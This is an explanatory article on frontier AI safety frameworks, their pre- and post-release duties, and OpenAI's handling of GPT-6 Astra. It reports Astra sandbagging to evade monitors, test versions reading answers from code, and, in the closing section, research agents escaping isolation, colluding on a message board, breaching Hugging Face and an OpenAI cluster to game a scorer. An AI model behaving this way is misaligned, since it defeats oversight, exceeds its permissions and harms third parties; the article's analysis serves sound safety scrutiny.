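# Frontier AI safety frameworks: what they require before and after release, and whether they are followed

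## What a safety framework is and what its two phases are

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its most capable models for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks divide the company's duties into those it must meet before releasing a model and those that begin at release, when people or organisations outside the company can first use the model.

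### Frontier models and the harms in question

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Under the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a frontier model must "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so the bar rises as models improve. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability. It sets no fixed threshold for computing power, and the boundary can shift with the tools and permissions a system has.

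Lawmakers want a threshold that is easier to measure than capability. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, which it cannot do for capability. But capability can rise without more training computation. Bengio and colleagues report large gains from letting models use more computing power while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out.

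Frameworks deal with catastrophes. The research organisation METR, which tests frontier models, suggests one possible cut-off in its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*: thousands of deaths, or damage equivalent to billions of dollars. METR also compared twelve companies' documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found three dangers that recur most often:

- Biological weapons, which many companies group with chemical ones. A model might give a novice the help needed to make a known agent, or help an expert design a new one.
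- Cyberattacks. A model might automate or strengthen attacks, for instance on the systems that run power or water.
- Automated AI research. A model that does the work of expert AI researchers harms nobody directly. The worry is speed, since capabilities could then grow faster than the measures meant to keep them safe.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) covers the same three dangers, describing them as the ones the main frontier companies track. Companies treat a fourth danger, loss of human control over an AI system, less uniformly. In METR's comparison, Naver and xAI list it by name. Google DeepMind lists misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and the start-up Magic lists autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself across servers and manages its own upkeep. The frameworks mostly leave out everyday harms, though Cohere's includes discriminatory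 outputs and insecure code.

### From one policy in 2023 to twelve

METR put forward the idea in 2023. Anthropic published version 1.0 of its policy that September, the earliest entry for the company in METR's *Published company policies*. A month later, the UK government asked frontier companies to publish their safety policies before the first AI Safety Summit, which it was hosting at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. It also issued a list of nine kinds of practice to help readers compare the policies. Many leading companies had already committed to six of the nine in July 2023, including red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and let anyone with a copy run it. The six did not include the central idea of the later frameworks, which the government called responsible capability scaling. Under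 this practice, a company decides in advance which levels of risk call for which protections, and prepares to pause if the protections are missing.

Policymakers who act early on a possible danger may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". A rule written in advance that takes effect only when tests show a dangerous ability partly avoids the dilemma, because it places little burden on a company while its models are weak. The UK government also gave a commercial reason for such rules, arguing that openness about safety can raise public trust and that trust drives adoption.

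The practice spread at the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, where sixteen developers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They could change their approach if they explained the change publicly. Four more companies joined later. The promise was voluntary, but California now requires large developers to publish a framework because it found that voluntary reporting was not consistent enough, according to the text of *California SB 53* (2025).

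By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight of the twenty signatories had published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

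Twelve still seems to be the best figure in late 2026. *Silent Revision* (2026), a September study of how frameworks change, covers twelve developers, though that is a sample and perhaps not a fresh count. In its July *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no published framework at Zhipu (now Z.ai), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and told Mistral to publish a full one. The number also depends on what counts. The World Internet Conference cites a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, now in version 2.0, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, neither of which is among METR's twelve. It also cites a separate safety commitment that a Chinese industry alliance organised for companies in China.

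### The conditional rule

Most frameworks rest on a rule of this form:

If a model reaches threshold T, safeguards S must be in place before action A.

T is a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability. The company checks whether a model has reached it by running evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do. These tests need elicitation, an effort to bring out the model's full ability, because a dangerous model can look harmless if the testers don't try hard enough. S stands for the safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, limiting who has access, or protecting the weights from theft. A is the step the company may not take without those safeguards. It can be release or an earlier step, as two thresholds from OpenAI's framework and one from METR's template for smaller developers show.

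| Rule | Threshold T | Safeguards S | Action A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, "High" | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Release |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, "Critical" | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can itself carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a threat when connected to tools | Safeguards to the same standard | Development itself, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
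| METR's template, automated AI research | Left blank for the developer to fill in | A published plan for keeping safety techniques in step with capabilities, and a safety case | Internal deployment |

Internal deployment means using a model for practical work inside the company that built it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

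The UK government added two steps to the basic rule. After installing safeguards S, the company should assess the residual risk (the risk that remains), because safeguards chosen in advance may turn out to be too weak. If S is not in place when the model reaches T, the company should be ready to pause.

The rule constrains a company only as far as people can tell whether a model has reached T, so the government recommended tests specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on the result. It also conceded that nobody could yet devise tests that would reliably catch every risk. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, which are easy to check but may measure the wrong thing. Microsoft instead describes its thresholds in words and defends this as more flexible. Such descriptions can come closer to the real danger, but they leave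 more to the judgement of the company that wants to release the model.

Around this rule METR identifies nine common elements. The counts show how many of the twelve frameworks contained each one in December 2025.

| Element | What the company commits to | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Name the abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new protections | 9 |
| Model weight security | Keep unauthorised people from obtaining the weights | 11 |
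| Deployment mitigations | Limit access and model behaviour so that users cannot exploit dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Stop deployment if the abilities arrive before the protections | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | Stop developing the model in the same case | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Test in a way that does not understate the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | State when tests take place and how often | 9 |
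| Accountability | Set up internal and external oversight of the framework | 12 |
| Updates | Revise the framework from time to time by a stated procedure | 12 |

All twelve companies promise mitigations, oversight and updates, but fewer include the elements that make the rule effective. On METR's reading, three frameworks (Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's) lack capability thresholds, the T in the rule. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all nine elements. Cohere's contains four. The counts include every element that is present, however weak its wording, and some are probably out of date. Anthropic has published five further versions of its policy since the one METR used, according to METR's index, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on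 their own.

### Two phases, divided by release

A framework has a two-phase design if it sorts its main duties into those that apply before a model's release and those that apply from release onward. Release is the moment the company first makes the model available to outside users. The company may not release the model until it has met the first-phase duties. Second-phase duties last for as long as the model remains available.

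In the first phase, the company typically evaluates the model, compares the results with its thresholds, installs safeguards, judges the residual risk and decides whether to release. When it releases a model, it usually also publishes a system card, which is a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. In the second phase, it monitors how people use the model, tests again when something important changes, responds to incidents, and restricts or withdraws the model if necessary. For risks that are urgent, widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference also recommends two phases, in which developers assess the risks before deployment and then stay ready to intervene, for example by having a human take over or returning to an earlier version.

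If a company gives a model to a few customers in March and to everyone in June, R falls in March. An external assessor is a person or body outside the company that examines its models, safeguards or conduct. Giving an assessor access to a model does not count as release, because the examination is often part of the first phase.

The two-phase design describes where a framework puts most of its duties, and hardly any framework fits it perfectly. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold takes effect during development, and METR finds that companies typically schedule evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. The UK government pointed out in 2023 that a dangerous model can do harm without being released, if it leaks, if someone steals it, or if something goes wrong in internal deployment.

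METR's template for smaller developers also has two steps, and it is easy to confuse with this design. METR wrote it for companies whose models are well behind the frontier, for which a full programme of dangerous-capability testing would be out of proportion. Such a company starts with light "Pre-Frontier Measures", mainly cheap benchmark tests, and may treat its models as safe from catastrophic risk as long as three conditions hold:

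1. The models score below a general capability threshold, which the developer sets beneath the best results of early 2024.
2. They score below "pre-hazard" thresholds on tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research, well under the level of human experts.
3. The developer has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data.

The template leaves the scores blank but gives reference points. For example, human experts scored 79% on one test of laboratory protocols, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 73.1%.

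If any condition fails, the "Frontier Measures" apply. The company must then run a thorough capability evaluation on the model that caused the failure and on any later model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated. It must also run one every six months, whether or not it has trained such a model. It must halt frontier development if it cannot confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's capabilities, and it must hire an outside organisation to audit its compliance every year. METR warns that even these measures may be inadequate for companies building the most advanced models.

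The template applies measures according to a model's capability, regardless of whether the model has been released. A model can trigger the Frontier Measures even if it is never released, and a weak model can stay on the market for years under the light measures. The two designs can also be combined, since the template calls for evaluations both before and after deployment.

### Coverage, adherence and effectiveness

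People who ask whether a framework is good may be asking about coverage, adherence or effectiveness. Coverage is which companies, risks, stages and decisions the written commitments address, and how precisely. Adherence is whether the company did what it committed to do. Effectiveness is whether following the framework lowers the risk.

A company can adhere perfectly to a framework that has poor coverage and effectiveness. Suppose an invented company, Larkfield AI, makes one promise in its framework. Before each release, it will test the model on 100 multiple-choice biology questions and publish the score, and if the score is above 80, it will switch on a filter that blocks any message naming one of thirty pathogens. Larkfield's adherence is perfect, since it runs the test every time, publishes every score, and switches on the filter before releasing a model that scores 84. But the framework's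 coverage is poor, because it doesn't mention cyberattacks, automated research or loss of control, and it sets no duties after release. Its effectiveness is also poor, because users can get past the filter by misspelling a pathogen's name, which leaves the risk unchanged.

Coverage, adherence and effectiveness each require different evidence. Anyone with the framework document can judge coverage. Judging adherence requires records of what the company did, many of which the company never shares. Judging effectiveness requires evidence about the risk itself, such as whether determined attackers can get around the safeguards.

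Weak coverage can also make it impossible to judge whether a company follows its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that readers could hardly determine whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54% in that assessment, three times the median of about 18%. These scores rate only the documents, so a company could score high and still not follow its framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded separately whether each signatory had published a framework and how far it had implemented it. The institute could not determine the extent of implementation for at least two companies, and its best rating, "substantially implemented", relied on the company's own answers to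 a survey.

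## Before release: thresholds, tests and the decision to deploy

Before release, a company has to choose which risks to track, set a threshold for each one and compare the model with those thresholds. Someone then has to approve the release. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all follow these steps in roughly the same order. They differ most in how they treat the highest-risk models, which may be too dangerous even to continue training.

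OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all revised their frameworks since the start of 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, from 15 April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called it "the foundation" of its approach in a separate document on its legal duties. OpenAI promised in August to extend the framework, but no version 3 seems to have appeared by December. Google DeepMind uses version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, which builds on the third version. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced that version in September 2025. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is version 2, from 7 April 2026, and replaces the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta appears to have revised its text since April.

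### Choosing the risks and writing the thresholds

OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the model to the harm, OpenAI must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe, out of reach with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria. OpenAI is still studying a second list of capabilities, such as autonomous replication and help with nuclear weapons, and has set no High or Critical level for these.

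Meta's four criteria are nearly the same, and OpenAI acknowledges Meta's earlier framework as one source of its own. Yet the companies track different risks. Meta tracks loss of control alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in September 2025, meaning the ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework because the risk did not fit the criteria, and it now deals with persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. A risk that builds up slowly, or that nobody can measure well, fails OpenAI's criteria however serious it may turn out to be.

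The next step is to describe the level of danger at which the company must act.

| Company | Level | When a model reaches it | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | It significantly increases an existing route to severe harm | Secure the model during development and install sufficient safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI | Critical | It opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent | Install sufficient safeguards during development too, and halt development until a Critical standard exists |
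| Google DeepMind | Tracked Capability Level | It may pose a less extreme risk | Spot and evaluate the risk early |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | It may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody mitigates it | Review a safety case before external launch |
| Meta | High | Its deployment could be a material factor in a catastrophe | Deploy only with tested safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |
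| Meta | Critical | Its continued development could be such a factor, or its deployment would be the essential one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Meet the same condition for deployment, and continue development only if the risk is acceptable |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind start from what a model can do, while Meta starts from a catastrophic outcome and works backwards. One such outcome is the automated exploitation of zero-days (flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) in popular software, leading to mass casualties or major financial loss. Meta derives from this a threat scenario in which an AI system cheaply finds flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. It then identifies the capability this scenario would require, reliably finding and exploiting flaws in large real-world programs, and designs its tests around that.

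Meta's Critical level is hard to apply as written. A model can reach it because Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment, yet Meta may deploy such a model if it mitigates the risk. These rules are consistent only if Meta changes the deployment, for example by offering the model to fewer people. Meta also gives two standards for continuing development. Its table of thresholds allows development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", while the explanation below the table calls for safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. In the 2025 version, the instruction at this level was "Stop". But the new version covers more models, because a model now reaches High if it could contribute substantially to a threat scenario, whereas before it had to be the essential factor.

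### Testing the model and reading the result

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that would suggest a dangerous level of ability. If the results leave doubt, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by human experts. Testers try to match the best that a real attacker could get out of the model by using its highest settings, the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models after release.

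The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. (OpenAI notes that this report and the later one on safeguards have counterparts in Anthropic's policy.) The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. It weighs all the evidence together, so a score above the indicative threshold does not determine its finding. This protects against a badly designed test, but outsiders cannot work out the classification from the scores.

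Meta's cybersecurity rule is more mechanical. The first tests are simple challenges, such as breaking into a single weakly defended machine, and the model gets ten attempts at each. If it succeeds on fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rates it Moderate or lower and needs no further cyber testing to set the rating. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and does not deploy it until harder tests are complete.

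Ten attempts make this a low bar. If a model solves a challenge with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)^10.

This equals 75% when p is about 13%, so a model that fails 87% of its attempts can still receive the provisional High rating. To confirm that rating, the model must do something much harder, such as completing an attack on a realistic corporate network without triggering any standard alarms, or producing working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. Meta's rule has a useful default, because a model that does well on the easy tests stays at High until Meta has evidence for a lower rating.

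Google DeepMind also runs early-warning tests, then a broader assessment in which it identifies risks, analyses the model's capabilities and explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable. According to Flynn and colleagues, the company applies some safety and security measures before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level.

### Leaving a safety margin

Suppose a company sets a threshold of 40% on a test of hacking skill, and its new model scores 30%. The testers believe that better elicitation, such as better prompts or tools, might add 15 points. (All these numbers are invented.) A cautious company adds the 15 points before it makes the comparison:

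30% + 15 points = 45%, which is above 40%.

It treats the threshold as reached and installs the safeguards. In effect, it acts on any measured score of 25% or more.

A company that leaves out the margin compares the model's score of 30% with the threshold of 40%, concludes that the model is below the threshold and releases it without the safeguards. A few weeks later, a user writes a better tool for the model, which raises the released model's score to 45%. The company scored the test correctly, but it compared what its testers got out of the model in a limited time with a threshold meant for what an attacker could get out of it over the model's lifetime. If the company has published the weights, it can't undo the release.

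Chance adds more uncertainty. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 30% has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 39%. Adding the 15 points for elicitation raises the range to 36% to 54%. A company that always acted on the top of the range would install safeguards for a model with a measured score of only 18%. That model might well be harmless, in which case the safeguards would restrict its users without protecting anyone. A longer test would narrow the confidence interval, but only better elicitation would reduce the 15 points.

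OpenAI made an adjustment of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers four tests of whether the model could help a novice create a known biological threat. Astra refused to answer many of the questions, so its raw scores understated its knowledge. OpenAI therefore also calculated an adjusted score that counts every refusal as correct.

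| Test | Raw score | Adjusted score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Correcting published lab protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Correcting unpublished lab protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

Counting refusals as successes changed the outcome of the tacit knowledge test, which has 60 questions. Astra's raw score was equivalent to 38 correct answers, well below the threshold of 48, and the adjustment raised it to 54. Astra ended up above the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI classified it as High for biological and chemical risk as a precaution.

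The adjusted score is an upper bound only with respect to refusals. It leaves out any gains from better scaffolding, longer attempts or additional training, all of which OpenAI lists as ways to draw out more ability. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to account for such uncertainty but gives no number or formula for doing so. Readers therefore cannot tell how close a model must come to a threshold before OpenAI treats it as having crossed it.

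### Safeguards, residual risk and the person who signs

Once a model reaches a threshold, the company must show that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI considers two ways the harm could happen. A malicious user could exploit the model, or the model could cause the harm itself because it is misaligned. For malicious users, OpenAI can rely on one or more of three claims: they cannot get the model to help, monitors will catch them before they do too much harm, or only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, the possible claims include that it cannot carry out the task alone, that it reliably follows instructions, and that it has no access to the systems it would need. A Safeguards Report lists the measures against each way the harm could happen, gives evidence of how well they work, and estimates the residual risk.

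This reasoning is close to a safety case, which Google DeepMind reviews before the external launch of any model that has reached a relevant Critical Capability Level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also applies this review to large-scale internal deployment. In a safety case, a company might claim, for example, that offering a model to paying customers will not materially raise the chance that a novice makes a known pathogen. It might support this with evidence that the model refuses dangerous requests, that a filter catches most of the requests the model fails to refuse, and that staff close suspicious accounts within hours. A reviewer then looks for the weakest part of the argument. The red team may have tested the filter only in English, or a banned customer may be able to open a new account the same day. A list of safeguards would not expose these gaps, because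 nobody would have had to explain why the safeguards are enough.

OpenAI's standard for residual risk is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as setting stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on the blog ailabwatch, objected that the phrase gives almost no information, since it would be the right standard for any level of danger. The criticism seems fair, judging by the text alone. An appendix suggests useful measurements, such as how long OpenAI takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals), but only as illustrations, and it sets no values.

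Meta does give numerical criteria for one test of dangerous biological questions, including safe responses at least 80% of the time in normal use and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of attacks. The 40% looks low for a model that Meta has rated High, because it allows unsafe responses in up to 60% of attacked cases. Meta calls the figures illustrative and may raise them for more capable models. It also requires strong additional evidence that the safeguards withstand attack. Even so, a specific figure is easier for readers to challenge than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize".

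At OpenAI and Meta, executives of the company that will profit from the release make the final decision on whether the risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates decides. That person can accept the residual risk, and can decide without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards, although Meta writes elsewhere in the framework that deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. Flynn and colleagues do not name the person who decides at Google DeepMind.

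### GPT-6 Astra under OpenAI's rules

Astra was the first model OpenAI classified as Critical. OpenAI had classified Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. A model meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

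On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to this view the night before, based on preliminary tests and expert judgement. It introduced stricter security for Astra, including isolated test environments and monitoring of every use of the model as an agent, and paused only the internal Astra work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

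Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and OpenAI had yet to move a significant number of Astra workloads to more secure systems. Astra was only one reason for the slowdown. In July, other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the two-week pause as a response to that incident. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

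On 1 September OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected this score was too high, because Astra might have seen the flaws during training. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, remembered a different one and used that. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on it, and discovered and used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, it also built an attack that broke out of a well-defended browser when the browser opened a web page, and another that took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. These examples cover a few systems and the threshold refers to "many", so the designation still required judgement.

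OpenAI concluded at the same time that its safeguards were sufficient for release. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, leaving 8.5% for other safeguards to catch, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

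The release followed on 3 September, but OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user might have to review a flagged action before continuing, while a task running through the programming interface would stop.

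Version 2 required some of these steps, and OpenAI chose others.

| Step | Did version 2 require it? |
|---|---|
| Stricter controls on Astra during development | Yes, since the duty covers models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI chose the particular controls |
| Pause of Astra work that did not meet those controls | Not in this form. The text provides for a halt to development in general |
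| Public warning on 7 August | No |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | No |
| Hold on the largest training run until 28 August | Not by name, though it was one way to put safeguards in place during development |
| Decision on Astra's level before release | Yes |
| Finding that the safeguards were sufficient | Yes |
| Limits on advanced cybersecurity use | Not specifically. OpenAI had to minimise the risk, and restricted access is one permitted method |
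| Publication of test results and safeguards | Yes, for major deployments |

It is less clear whether OpenAI should have stopped work on Astra altogether. Under version 2, when a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The published text details controls only for High models.

The wording favours OpenAI in two respects. The halt applies to models that have reached Critical, and on 7 August OpenAI had found only that it could not rule this out. The rule also does not require OpenAI to set out the protections for such a model in the framework, and OpenAI had described those it considered necessary by the time of the formal designation. However, OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and the 2025 text was still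 in place when it designated Astra. OpenAI also did not state how well its new protections would have to work to meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI probably complied with the wording, but only because the wording is so permissive. It lets a company write its own Critical standard while still deciding whether the model is Critical, so the halt never begins. Under the cautious rule in the hacking example, "cannot rule out" would have counted as reaching the threshold, and the halt would have taken effect on 7 August.

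OpenAI's procedures have since changed more than its framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that OpenAI now uses safety cases and requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before release. OpenAI had also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### Whether a test can show that an ability is absent

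The main objection to this sequence is that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. One experiment was enough to show that Astra could break out of a well-defended browser. If it had failed a thousand times, the reason might still have been that the testers were using the wrong tools.

Even when testers use the right tools, repeated failures don't rule out success. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3/n. After 300 failures, the true rate could still be 1%, which would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. This calculation also assumes that the attacker uses the same methods as the testers and that the model performs as well as it can during testing. The second assumption may not hold, because OpenAI reported in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could deliberately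 underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade its monitors.

A biology test that OpenAI has now retired could understate one model's ability and overstate another's. Models had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and OpenAI did not tell them that exactly one would. Astra scored 0.0%, compared with 7.6% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who knew there was one right answer and guessed at random would score about 20%. Astra seems unlikely to know less about proteins than the older model, so its zero probably has more to do with how it handled the question. OpenAI also found that some unfinished versions of Astra had worked out the number of correct answers from the name of a variable in the test's software, which could inflate their scores.

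Defenders of the frameworks can reply that a company need not prove a model lacks a dangerous capability if it takes precautions when in doubt. OpenAI did so when it classified Astra as High in biology, while acknowledging that laboratory studies might later show the classification was unnecessary. It also tightened security for Astra 25 days before the formal cyber designation. Meta applies the same principle automatically through its provisional High rating.

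Precaution of this sort has limits. It needs some warning sign to act on, so it does nothing about a model that scores low on every test. It also becomes much more burdensome near the top of the scale. A false alarm at High means extra safeguards, but one at Critical could stop development, so companies have a strong incentive to ask for more proof at the level where a missed danger would be worst. To decide whether Astra was Critical in biology, OpenAI used four tests, including one of predicting which engineered virus shells would assemble properly. Astra scored 0.528 on that test, against a threshold of 0.600, and was below the threshold on the other three, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. OpenAI had reason to trust these results more than most, because it also tested a version of Astra with its refusals removed. But it calls the thresholds preliminary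 and says that setting one is difficult for three of the four tests. It was in effect inferring that an ability was absent, which is the step the objection rules out.

A company can also answer the objection in a safety case by assuming that the model has the dangerous ability and arguing that the safeguards will hold anyway. It then no longer matters whether a test missed the ability, but the company has to show that its safeguards have no serious gaps, and red-teamers can't prove that by failing to find one. OpenAI concedes this about its alignment tests in a note it added to the system card on 9 September: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

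The problem is more manageable for safeguards than for capabilities, because a company can use several layers of safeguards and repair them after release. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of jailbreak requests. If a filter missed one harmful request in ten, and its failures were independent of Astra's, about 0.85% of the jailbreak requests would get through. The real share would probably be higher, since a prompt that gets past the model may also be more likely to get past the filter. A good safety case would test for this by running the successful jailbreaks against the filter.

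The objection therefore rules out inferring from a score below the threshold that a model can be released without safeguards. It is weaker against a framework that requires the company to act when in doubt and to state the size of its margin. OpenAI's table of biology scores partly meets that requirement. It lists raw scores, adjusted scores and thresholds side by side, so a sceptical reader can add a larger margin and see whether the classification changes. On the one test where Astra stayed below the threshold for High, the margin would have to be 8.6 points larger to change the classification.

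## Training and use inside the company

A model can run inside a company for months before anyone outside can use it. During that time the company trains and evaluates it, and often uses it for tasks such as working on the company's own code. Critics argue that a framework organised around release leaves most of this period uncovered. They reason that a model can do harm before release, that companies may run internal models with fewer safeguards than released ones, and that a duty triggered by release does not apply until then. If all three premises hold, a company could follow its framework exactly while an unreleased model attacked someone else's computers. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model attacked another company's computers, so these premises can be tested against a real case.

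### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of them, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of the activity described here. In July OpenAI was testing this model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. It ran many copies as agents, which could use tools and take many steps on their own. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. They traded messages on an improvised message board and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There they took a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect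 on its customers' data.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

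The agents most often joined to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick it. Many had already got the answers by cheating but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part.

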